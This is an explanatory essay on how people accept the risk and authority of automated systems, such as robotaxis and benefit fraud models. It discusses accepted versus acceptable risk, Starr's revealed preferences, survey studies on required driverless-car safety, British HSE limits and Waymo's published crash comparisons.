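# Accepting Machine Risk and Algorithmic Authority, from Driverless Cars to Public Benefits

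## What does it mean to accept a machine's risk and its authority?

Companies and public authorities increasingly let computer systems make decisions that people used to make case by case, such as when a car should brake or which benefit claims to check for fraud. Some of these decisions can injure people, and others determine what people are entitled to. Public acceptance therefore involves both the risk of harm from these systems and the authority of their results. Three imaginary people illustrate the difference.

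A rider orders a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, and gets in. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing in front of it. In the same city, a parent claims help with childcare costs, and a fraud model, a program that scores claims for signs of fraud, flags the claim. The benefits office withholds the money until the parent sends more documents.

The rider chose this risk and gets a trip home in return. The pedestrian did not choose it and could avoid the car only by staying off the city's streets. The parent faces a decision about one particular family, made largely by a program, rather than a risk of physical injury. Someone in this position is usually called a decision subject.

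In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes first identifying who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides. One person may have more than one of these roles. For a single robotaxi trip, the rider has all three. The pedestrian bears the risk, and perhaps benefits too if robotaxis make the street safer. The parent benefits from the childcare scheme and bears the risk of being wrongly flagged, but decides nothing.

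These roles fit injury better than they fit judgement. A robotaxi that hits somebody has failed at its task, but a fraud model that stops a payment may have done what the office bought it to do. The parent can object even to a correct flag, on the ground that a program should not have decided the matter. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) draws a similar distinction between the practical problem of managing risk from driverless cars and the gap in legitimacy that opens when public authorities delegate their powers to algorithms. The two problems overlap somewhat, since a city that admits robotaxis to its streets exercises authority over pedestrians, and the parent runs a real risk of going without money.

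### Accepted risk and acceptable risk

A risk is accepted if people or institutions in fact tolerate it, and acceptable if some stated standard justifies it. A risk can be one without being the other. Observation can establish that a risk is accepted, but showing that it is acceptable requires an argument.

Ordinary traffic is the plainest case of an accepted risk. More than a million people a year die in road accidents around the world, by Chesterman's figure, and people go on driving. Whether those deaths are acceptable depends on the standard, and many standards would condemn them. A robotaxi service could be in the opposite position. Suppose that its cars injured half as many people per mile as human drivers do, and that the city had set "safer than a human driver" as its test. The risk would be acceptable by that test, and the residents might still want the cars gone. (Rival tests exist,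 and they can give different verdicts on the same car.)

Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, explains why public acceptance of a risk does not show that the risk is ethically acceptable. Acceptance can rest on bad information. In a Louisiana case that Taebi takes from earlier work by Wigley and Shrader-Frechette, a company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without telling them that the plant would enrich uranium or giving them a quantified estimate of the danger. The company also consulted the wrong communities, choosing some at a distance and passing over those closest to the proposed sites. A robotaxi company that polled only its riders would make the same mistake, because pedestrians also bear the risk. Compensation complicates matters further, since it can be a fair repayment to a community for carrying a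 burden, or it can be a bribe.

Taebi is just as critical of ethicists who work out what is acceptable without asking anyone. People who live with a risk have a right to know about it, and they often know things about their surroundings that the analyst does not. But asking them is a weaker requirement than getting each person's permission. Informed consent works in medicine, where usually only one patient's interests are at stake. Requiring it for a road or a power plant would give every affected person a veto, and hardly any collective project would go ahead.

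### Use, trust, consent and acquiescence

Acceptance is also easy to confuse with trust, consent and acquiescence, which often accompany it. Weggemans (2025), in *Computer Says No*, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another does because one expects it to turn out well. Consent is an act that gives somebody a permission they did not have before, as when an owner lets a neighbour borrow a car. Acquiescence means putting up with something that one sees no practical way to change. Acceptance requires more than acquiescence, because a person who accepts something is ready to let it go on even if they could stop it.

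To accept a machine's risk and authority is to think that it may fairly be allowed to operate and to be willing to let it continue if the choice were yours. A person can accept a machine without using it, trusting it or consenting to it. For example, on a street where a robotaxi company has started to operate, a nurse who finishes work after the last bus might ride home in one of the cars, although she thinks them unsafe and signs petitions to have them removed. She uses the service but neither trusts nor accepts it. Her small son rides with her but has not consented. A retired engineer nearby would trust the car with his life but has never needed one. He does not accept the service, because he thinks the company should have waited for a public vote. A student agreed to the app's terms to get a voucher but then became too afraid to ride, so she consented without using or trusting the service.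 The man who runs the corner shop will not ride and doubts the company's safety figures, but he accepts the service because he thinks the city may fairly allow the trial and would let it continue if he could choose.

The pedestrian crosses this street every morning because her job is on the other side. She has only acquiesced.

Counting rides would make the nurse look like a supporter, and counting complaints would miss the pedestrian. By the definition above, "accepted risk" includes risks that people merely tolerate (Taebi also counts toleration as social acceptance), so a risk can be accepted on a street where few residents accept it in the fuller sense.

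Silence can count as tacit consent, but only under strict conditions, according to the philosopher A. John Simmons, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) summarises. Everyone must understand the behaviour as a form of consent, it must be clear how and when to give it, and refusing must not be too hard. Silence at a board meeting after the chair has called for objections can meet these conditions, but the silence of a pedestrian walking to work does not. David Hume illustrated the difficulty of refusing in the eighteenth century with the example of a person carried onto a ship against their will. That person stays aboard because the alternative is a stormy sea, and nobody could sensibly take this for agreement to the captain's rule. The example is not decisive, since people do bind themselves to avoid terrible outcomes, for instance when they buy health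 insurance. But someone who buys insurance performs an act that everyone recognises as an agreement, which the pedestrian does not.

### Algorithmic authority

The American writer Clay Shirky used the phrase "algorithmic authority" in a 2009 blog post, which P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* reproduces at length. He had in mind search engines and Wikipedia, which combine material from many sources that nobody has fully vetted. No editor approves the result before it appears, and no human vouches for it by saying, in Shirky's words, "Trust this because you trust me." Individuals first come to rely on such a tool because it gives good results. It gains authority only after they notice that everyone around them relies on it too, and the group accepts that looking something up there answers the question. Shirky regards this authority as a social agreement and a matter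 of degree, ranging from what will settle a bet in a bar to what a doctoral candidate may cite in defending a dissertation. In 2009, most algorithmic authority was near the lower end of that range.

Shirky admitted that the boundaries were loose (people also trust spreadsheets) and that a better name might replace this one. The name stayed, but its meaning changed. *Algorithmic Authority* (Lustig, Pine and colleagues, 2016) uses it for the power of algorithms to manage human action as well as to influence what information people see, and its examples include hiring and firing. Someone who dislikes a search engine can try another, but a worker whom an algorithm has dismissed has no such choice, and neither does the parent. Algorithmic authority, defined to cover both kinds of case, is the standing of a computer system's output as something to be acted on without a person deciding the case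 afresh.

Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to do something. A doctor's diagnosis has theoretical authority, and a speed limit has practical authority. Shirky's examples are all theoretical. The fraud flag also starts out as theoretical, an estimate that a claim looks suspicious, but becomes practical once the office routinely stops payment on every flagged claim. The model then has authority mainly over the caseworker, who follows the flag without reopening the file. The parent may never have heard of the model, and instead feels the power of the office that uses it.

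Authority in this sense differs from force and persuasion, a contrast Weggemans borrows from Hannah Arendt. He argues that it also differs from trust, because people sometimes follow a computer they believe is wrong. He gives the example of a touring cyclist who rode into a motorway tunnel in Amsterdam. The cyclist had seen the red signs and remembered thinking that he was not allowed in, but his navigation app told him to enter. This story could equally show too much trust in the app. A caseworker is a clearer example, since she may doubt an algorithm's flag but still act on it because departing from it would take extra time and a justification.

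None of this settles whether anyone ought to follow the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a state a de facto authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them believe that it has the right to rule. Whether it has that right is a separate, normative question. The word "legitimacy" covers both the belief and the right, which causes much confusion. The encyclopedia's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) recounts that the sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate when its members believe in it, and thought such belief made an order more stable than self-interest or habit could. This is perceived legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is actually having a right to decide, and political philosophers have proposed several tests for it.

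Claimants at the benefits office can misjudge whether the fraud model is legitimate. They might believe that it is fair and properly authorised when it is neither, or regard it as an outrage when the office has every right to use it, with sound legal backing and a working appeals desk. Perceived legitimacy relates to authority roughly as acceptance relates to risk. Both are facts about people's attitudes that surveys can measure.

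### Learned systems

Part of the unease about these machines comes from how developers build them. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A benefits office might use a rule that flags every claim in which the declared income differs from the tax record by more than 10%. An official can read that rule, and a parent whose claim is flagged can argue that the rule is bad or that the office misapplied it.

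A learned system is software whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. To train a fraud model, developers collect past claims that investigators have marked as fraudulent or honest. The model uses a large set of adjustable numbers to compute a score for each claim. An automatic procedure compares the score with the investigators' mark and shifts the numbers slightly so that the next score will be closer. After many repetitions, the developers stop adjusting the numbers and run the model on new claims. If the parent moved house and changed working hours in the same month, those two facts together may push the score over the threshold, even though nobody wrote a rule against that.

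A large system may have millions or billions of these numbers. Anyone with access can print them all but will learn very little, because no single number stands for a rule and the effect of each depends on the others. Chesterman gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers gave it only the rules of the game, and in training it arrived at novel strategies that beat any human player.

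People find out what a large learned system does mostly by trying it on cases and watching the results. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include or happened to encounter. A pedestrian carrying a mattress across the road at dusk may be a combination that no test included. Some of the testing therefore happens while the system is in use, among people who never agreed to take part.

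Some learned systems, however, are small enough to read, such as a credit score that adds up ten weighted answers. Many of the systems that make decisions about citizens involve no learning at all. Even a crude formula has algorithmic authority if officials act on its result without reviewing the case.

### Driver assistance, driverless cars and remote assistance

Car makers and journalists use "self-driving" for very different machines. The engineering association SAE International publishes a scale from Level 0, where the human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car needs no human under any conditions. Most public debate concerns Levels 2 and 4.

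At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. This is driver assistance, which SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) classes under "Driver Support Systems", separate from the automated driving systems of Levels 3 to 5. Its safety depends on the person as much as on the software, and Chesterman notes that people who are not actively driving seldom stay alert for long. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the car does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets or certain weather, and if it cannot continue, it brings itself to a stop without asking a human to take over. A driverless car is a vehicle of this kind, with no human driver responsible, and a robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying riders, who have no driving duties.

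Driverless cars still rely on people for some help. When the software meets something it cannot resolve, such as a lane that may or may not be closed behind a row of cones, the car can send a question to a remote assistance agent. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents respond with advice the driving software may use or reject, and that they do not watch the cars continuously. A specially certified team in the United States also deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for roughly 43 cars, too few for constant supervision even if much of the fleet is parked.

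SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance using the example of a car that has to pass an obstacle. If a distant person drives the car past it, that is remote driving, and the vehicle counts as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car passes the obstacle by itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle counts as Level 4.

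Companies fall on both sides of this boundary. Senator Edward Markey's office questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Tesla replied that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo says it uses no remote driving. Some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but the company says in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that this has never happened outside training.

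All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff step in, so riders and pedestrians cannot know how much the cars rely on human judgement.

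## How safe must a machine be before people accept it?

A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis on its streets needs a level of risk to compare them with. Researchers and regulators have looked for one in the risks people already run, the risks people say they would accept, and the limits public authorities set. These levels can differ by a factor of almost a hundred, and much of the dispute over driverless cars comes from people relying on different ones.

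### The risks people already run

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed to infer acceptable risk from accident statistics, a method known as the revealed preference approach. He assumed that a society that has lived with a technology for decades has had time to balance its benefits against the deaths it causes, so the statistics show roughly how much risk people accept in return for the benefits. Starr estimated the risk of death and the monetary value of the benefits for a range of activities, and plotted one against the other.

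Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the relationships that Chauncey Starr reported. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People appeared to use the risk of dying from disease as a psychological yardstick for how much other risk to accept.

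Starr's basic assumption gives driverless cars an easy test. Liu, Wang and Vincent point out in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that if society has already struck the right balance for ordinary driving, an equally safe self-driving car should also be acceptable, since it promises at least the same benefits. Starr's thousandfold gap makes the test much harder. Taken literally, it would let a pedestrian, who never chose the risk, ask for the same car to be a thousand times safer than its rider would require.

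Otway and Cohen reran the analysis on Starr's data and found only weak support for the gap. The curve for involuntary risks was fitted to four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Without it, the best-fitting curve rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, while the curve for voluntary risks rose with a power of 1.8. Curves that differ this much in steepness cross, so the gap between them has no fixed size. Otway and Cohen considered any single ratio speculative.

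Starr's estimates of benefit were just as fragile. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, but another reasonable method gave about $100. Part of the evidence for the cubic relationship came from miners, whose wages rose with the danger of the work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted the wage miners would earn even in a perfectly safe mine, the relationship between risk and extra pay was close to a straight line.

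Classing motor vehicles as an involuntary risk is also odd. Drivers choose their trips, though many have no other way to get to work, and pedestrians choose neither the traffic nor its speed. The curve has so few points that moving this one to the voluntary side would have changed the result.

Even with better data, the method would treat behaviour as approval. Accident records show how many people died but not what people believed about the danger at the time, and they may have decided on poor information. They may also have had other reasons for what they did. Starr noticed that Americans drove more as driving became safer, and took this as society's judgement of acceptable risk. Otway and Cohen replied that while car travel grew about sevenfold, disposable incomes grew about fourfold, so people may have driven more because they could afford to. Starr's method would also count a pedestrian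 who merely puts up with traffic as someone who finds it acceptable.

### What people say they want

An alternative is to ask people which risks they accept, which is called the expressed preference approach. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon to judge 30 activities and technologies, ranging from bicycles and vaccinations to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, using wording close to the original.

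One group of participants ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them, gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion. The other group did the same for benefits. Everyone then said whether each item was too risky, about right or could be riskier, and by what factor. The instructions said that zero risk would be ideal but that safety involves trade-offs, and defined "acceptable" as safe enough given those trade-offs. Dividing the perceived risk by the factor gives the acceptable level. For example, motor vehicles scored 50 for risk. Participants who had rated risks wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, which puts the acceptable level at 6.3, while those who had rated benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer.

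Some of the results are hard to trust as guides to policy. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, yet the average participant wanted that risk left about the same. The group that had rated risks said skiing, which people choose freely, had to become about 12 times safer. That group had only 33 members, so a few extreme answers could shift its averages a lot. In 1978 people accepted somewhat more risk from activities they thought more beneficial, much as Starr would have predicted, but in 2013 this link had disappeared.

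The ranking of the risks, however, was nearly the same in both studies, 35 years apart, and so were the main reasons behind it. Participants had also rated each item on nine scales: whether people take the risk by choice, how soon the harm follows, how well those exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether skill or care can prevent it, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely an accident is to be fatal. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and statistical analysis reduced them to two dimensions. One is dread, which covers catastrophic and fatal risks and, in Slovic's later work, risks that people cannot control or that are unfairly distributed. The other is unfamiliarity, which covers risks that are new, delayed or poorly understood.

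Ordinary driving rates well on both dread and control. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated motor vehicles 2.6 out of 7 for dread, compared with 4.5 for commercial aviation and 5.3 for nuclear power. They also thought that skill and care protected a person much more in traffic (4.4) than in an airliner (2.7). Nobody in either study rated driverless cars, but the scales suggest why replacing the driver with software could change people's reactions even if the number of deaths stayed the same. The rider gives up control, as an airline passenger does, and the technology is new. Experts' risk judgments of the same 30 hazards were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, so an engineer and a resident who argue about whether a robotaxi is "too risky" may mean different things by the word.

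### Limits set by regulators

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety in Britain, classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* traces these classes to an earlier HSE framework called "Tolerability of Risk". For members of the public, HSE's 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* normally treats a chance of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable. It treats a chance below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and inspectors usually ask for no further action. "Tolerable" is a category in HSE's standard, not a finding about what the public tolerates.

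A risk between the two limits is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a condition that Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues stress in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. The operator has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. HSE's *HID’s approach to ‘as low as reasonably practicable’ (ALARP) decisions* (2025) tells inspectors how to judge this case by case when they assess a company's safety documents. If a robotaxi company came under the same rule, it would have to meet the 1 in 10,000 limit and also fit a better sensor unless the cost was grossly out of proportion to the gain in safety.

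HSE allows workers a higher limit, 1 in 1,000, because the public has the risk imposed on it. The regulator's allowance for choice is therefore a factor of ten, far below Starr's factor of a thousand. Neither number comes from a calculation. British policy also allows for concerns that a death rate does not measure, such as fairness or public reaction to a major disaster. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends that officials combine cost-benefit analysis with explicit steps to find out what people are worried about and why.

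Regulators of driverless cars have mostly preferred a relative test. In its 2017 guidelines, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving tied the introduction of the cars to evidence that they are safer than human drivers (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021, *How safe is safe enough?*). The underlying principle, called a positive risk balance, requires automated driving to cause no more harm overall than the human driving it replaces.

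This test is attractive because nobody has to say how many deaths are acceptable. But it ties the standard to how safe the roads already are, so a rather dangerous machine would pass in a country with very dangerous traffic. It also doesn't settle which human driver is the benchmark, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. And because it adds up all the harm, it doesn't account for who suffers it.

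### American roads on the British scale

The two kinds of limit are far apart, as US road deaths show. About 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day, or roughly 42,000 a year, according to *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, an essay by the American neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026). In a population of about 340 million, the average person's chance of dying on the road in a given year is about 1 in 8,100. If traffic became five times safer, that chance would fall to about 1 in 40,000.

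| | Deaths a year per million people | Yearly risk per person |
|---|---|---|
| American roads now | about 123 | about 1 in 8,100 |
| British limit for the public | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| American roads, five times safer | about 25 | about 1 in 40,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

By the British standard, ordinary American driving is an unacceptable risk. This does not depend much on the year. The toll of 37,000 that Shariff and colleagues give for 2018 is about one death per 8,800 people, and with today's population the toll would have to drop below 34,000 to meet the limit. Traffic five times safer would fall in the tolerable class but would still kill about 8,400 people a year. It would have to become about 25 times safer again to count as broadly acceptable.

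A fleet of driverless cars that replaced all human drivers and killed 41,000 people a year would have a positive risk balance but fail the British limit. Conversely, in a country where human drivers kill 1 person in 40,000 each year, a fleet that killed 1 in 20,000 would be within the British limit but double the number of deaths.

The comparison is rough because HSE's limits apply to people who live or work near a particular hazard, such as a chemical plant, while a national average combines couriers who drive all day with people who rarely go out. Most people killed on American roads were also travelling in vehicles, so the risk was less clearly imposed on them than the risk from a plant's fumes is on its neighbours.

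### What surveys say about driverless cars

In 2018 Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu published the first attempt to use the expressed preference method to measure how safe the public wants self-driving cars to be. According to Claims Journal, they surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China, asking half about human-driven cars and half about self-driving ones. Each person rated a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable.

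The researchers inferred how much safer a self-driving car should be instead of asking people directly. They found the death rate that a given share of each group would accept and divided one rate by the other. By this measure, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means preventing 75% to 80% of road deaths. The researchers then adapted the British classes to these results. They proposed to call self-driving cars unacceptable if they were less safe than human drivers, tolerable at four to five times as safe, and broadly acceptable at about a hundred times safer than present traffic, a level close to that of trains and airliners.

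Liu, Wang and Vincent later put similar questions to 549 people in South Korea. The ratio for deaths was 5.5 there and 4.7 in China, but the Chinese figure comes from the Tianjin survey, so only the Korean one is a new test. People were less demanding about smaller harms. The ratio for injuries was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both. The method avoids suggesting a number to respondents, but it relies on them reacting sensibly to rates as small as 1 in 10 million, which many people find hard to picture.

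To find out where the gap comes from, Liu and colleagues ran two experiments that held safety constant. In one, 292 Chinese students imagined riding in either a human-driven or a self-driving taxi, and read that it was as safe as one driven by the average human driver. On scales from 1 to 10, the students who imagined the self-driving taxi reported more fear and dread (6.3 against 4.0), less trust (5.4 against 6.4) and less acceptance of the risk (4.7 against 5.4). In the statistical analysis, the lower trust accounted for the lower acceptance, but the fear did not. The other experiment, with 273 South Korean students, found the same pattern. Liu and colleagues also asked these students whether they would be willing to ride, and fear affected their willingness more than trust did.

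These experiments cannot show that low trust causes low acceptance, because the students answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who dislikes a risk may report little trust because of that dislike. If low trust is the cause, one explanation is that the students did not quite believe what they had read. They had years of experience with human drivers but knew about the self-driving car's safety only from a sentence in the questionnaire.

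Another 120 South Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They accepted its risk about as readily as the earlier group had accepted the human driver's (both averaged 4.6), but they still felt more fear. This fits the estimate of four to five times but does not confirm it, because no group read about a taxi that was two or three times as safe.

In three studies with 4,566 Americans, Shariff and colleagues asked how safe a car would have to be before people would ride in it themselves. In the first study, 1,745 people answered on a slider from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents). Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver working for a ride-hailing company. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Participants also estimated what share of accidents would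 disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%.

Such confidence could explain the high demands. A driver who believes she avoids two thirds of other people's accidents sees no point in a car that avoids a tenth of them. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, by Bonnefon, one of the three researchers, draws the extreme conclusion that if only 2% of drivers think they are below average, only 2% will want a car that is slightly better than average. In the first two studies, people who thought more highly of their own driving did ask for safer cars.

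The third study tested whether people demand more safety from self-driving cars because they believe they drive better than average. About half of its 1,925 participants first read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. On average, these participants then placed themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers, while the others placed themselves at the 73rd. They also demanded less safety from a human driver than the others did, but about the same from a self-driving car. Overconfidence may therefore accompany high demands on machines without being the main reason for them.

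These figures are hard to compare with Liu's four to five times. In the second and third studies, people said what share of drivers the car should outperform, and in the third the average answer was 79% for a self-driving car and 68% for a human chauffeur. Being safer than 79% of drivers is different from avoiding 79% of accidents, and may take only a modest improvement if most drivers are about equally safe. The question in the second study mixed the two measures, because its examples described cuts in the risk of death but people answered with a rank among drivers. The studies do show that Americans expect more of a self-driving car than of a human chauffeur, and that few say they would accept a car only slightly safer than the average driver.

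The British public set an even higher standard. At the end of 2021, Tennant, Stares and colleagues asked 4,860 people how safe self-driving vehicles should be (*Driverless Futures?*, 2022). Of these, 61% wanted the vehicles to be far safer than even the best human driver, or to cause no serious collisions at all, while 18% would settle for the safety of an average driver or said that it did not matter.

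People with the most positive views of the technology were more likely than others to be among the 61% who set a high bar. Of the 18% who set a low one, 76% were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a self-driving vehicle, and several wrote that the whole thing was stupid or dangerous. They seem to have had no interest in specifying a safety level for something they did not want at all.

The British question also attached no price or delay to the stricter answers, whereas the American instructions from 1978 included a reminder that safety requires spending money and giving up convenience. Some of the 61% might have accepted a lower standard if perfect safety had meant waiting another twenty years.

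### Is this a double standard?

Slotkin argues that people hold driverless cars to too high a standard, because drivers compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves, and that people die as a result. The essay begins with a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic lights went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. No car crashed and nobody was hurt, but local news covered the story and a city supervisor called for a hearing, while the hundred or so deaths on American roads on a normal day did not make the news.

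The best-known estimate of the lives lost by waiting for safer self-driving cars is in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They compared allowing the cars on the road as soon as they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In their estimates, the earlier start saved hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years, and more than half a million in some scenarios. The cars would begin to prevent deaths sooner, and experience on real roads would help developers improve them faster.

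Most of that gain has to come from the cars improving once they are on the road. With 42,000 deaths a year, cars that were 10% safer would save 4,200 lives a year if they replaced every human driver overnight, or 126,000 over 30 years. An advantage of half a million lives would require the cars to become much safer than that soon, and to do so because they were already on the road. People also have to use them, and few of Shariff's respondents said they would ride in a car that was only 10% safer. Liu and colleagues add that such cars would still cause many crashes, and that the public reaction could set the technology back. These are reasons to doubt the size of RAND's figure, but waiting would still do harm because human drivers would go on killing people in the meantime.

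Some people, however, have good reason to ask for more than average safety. If a careful driver has half the average risk of a crash, switching to a car that is 10% safer than the average driver would increase her risk by 80%. She may be wrong about her own skill, as many of Shariff's respondents must have been, but the reasoning is sound. A pedestrian, by contrast, is exposed to every driver on the street, including drunk and tired ones, so even a car that is slightly safer than the average driver is a small improvement for her, provided that it is also safer for people on foot.

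Critics of the double-standard charge often reply that an imposed risk needs more justification than a chosen one. This is a good reason not to judge street traffic by the risks skiers accept. It is a weaker reason to treat robotaxis differently from ordinary cars, because human drivers impose risks on pedestrians too. One difference is that the risks of ordinary driving are mutual. A pedestrian endangered by her neighbours' driving in the morning may endanger them when she drives home in the evening. A robotaxi company earns money from the trip and faces no comparable risk from her. It may well owe her something in return, though a say in the matter or a share of the benefits could be as appropriate as a fivefold gain in safety.

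In surveys, people mostly do not accept the deaths that human drivers cause, contrary to another of Slotkin's assumptions. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer. Half of Liu's South Korean respondents would accept a yearly death rate from human-driven cars of about 1 in 100,000, but the actual rate was more than eight times as high. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times as high as the rate that half would accept. Most of the British respondents expected that there would always be road casualties, which Tennant and colleagues interpret as resignation. Much of the apparent acceptance of human driving is closer to acquiescence, and the people who want safer machines also want safer drivers.

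People still hold machines to a higher standard, and part of the gap looks like a mistake. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People preferred the first, although its overall chance of a bad outcome was nearly twice as high. Apparently, being hurt by something meant to protect them felt like a betrayal. Companies that sell driverless cars as a safety measure may provoke the same reaction when one of the cars kills somebody.

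Another part of the gap may be ordinary caution. People who are unsure whether the safety figures are right will want a margin, and the lower trust in Liu's experiments fits this explanation. If so, better evidence should shrink the gap, whereas a feeling of betrayal might persist regardless. The surveys cannot separate the two explanations because respondents were told how safe the car was but were not asked whether they believed it.

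Finally, all of these answers were hypothetical. The researchers collected them in 2021 or earlier, when very few respondents could have ridden in a driverless car. Shariff and colleagues concede that real behaviour could differ substantially, and mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after getting in. This weakens the case for writing "five times as safe" into law. It equally weakens the claim that the public would reject a car only slightly safer than a human driver, and much of the complaint about a double standard depends on that claim.

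## How safe are driverless cars, and how do we know?

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough data for a detailed comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In its latest safety data, released in September 2026, Waymo compares its cars' crashes with a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes average drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

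| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

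The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as error bars on charts, so the intervals in the table are calculated with the exact Poisson method, a standard way to express uncertainty about counts of rare events. These intervals allow for chance but assume that the benchmark is exactly right.

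On these figures, human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. That is a wider margin on injuries than respondents asked for in Liu and colleagues' surveys.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on three Waymo crashes. The count was also three in Waymo's data through December 2025, which covered 170.7 million miles, so the next 100 million miles added none. That could easily be luck, since at the earlier rate Waymo would have expected about two more, with about a 17% chance of none. It could also be a reporting delay, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report classifies it as serious, and marks it "unknown" until it has the report. In June 2026, for example, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal crash report in The Machine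 Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

Results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, meaning it had none in either city. The benchmark for Los Angeles was about ten crashes, so zero is strong evidence. In Atlanta it was about two, and average human drivers would have a 15% chance of also having none.

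### Building a human benchmark

Safety comparisons have to use crashes per mile, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if its driving improves. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell.

A fair comparison also needs to define a crash in the same way for automated cars and human drivers. A federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Until June 2025 the order covered any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. Figures for human drivers come from police records, which usually leave out crashes with less than about $1,000 of damage. Drivers often fail to report crashes above that threshold too.

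Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to deal with this mismatch in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They studied the years 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. After removing duplicates and incidents on private property, they counted 372 crashes of driverless Waymos, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a naive comparison would put the robotaxis' crash rate more than 80% higher.

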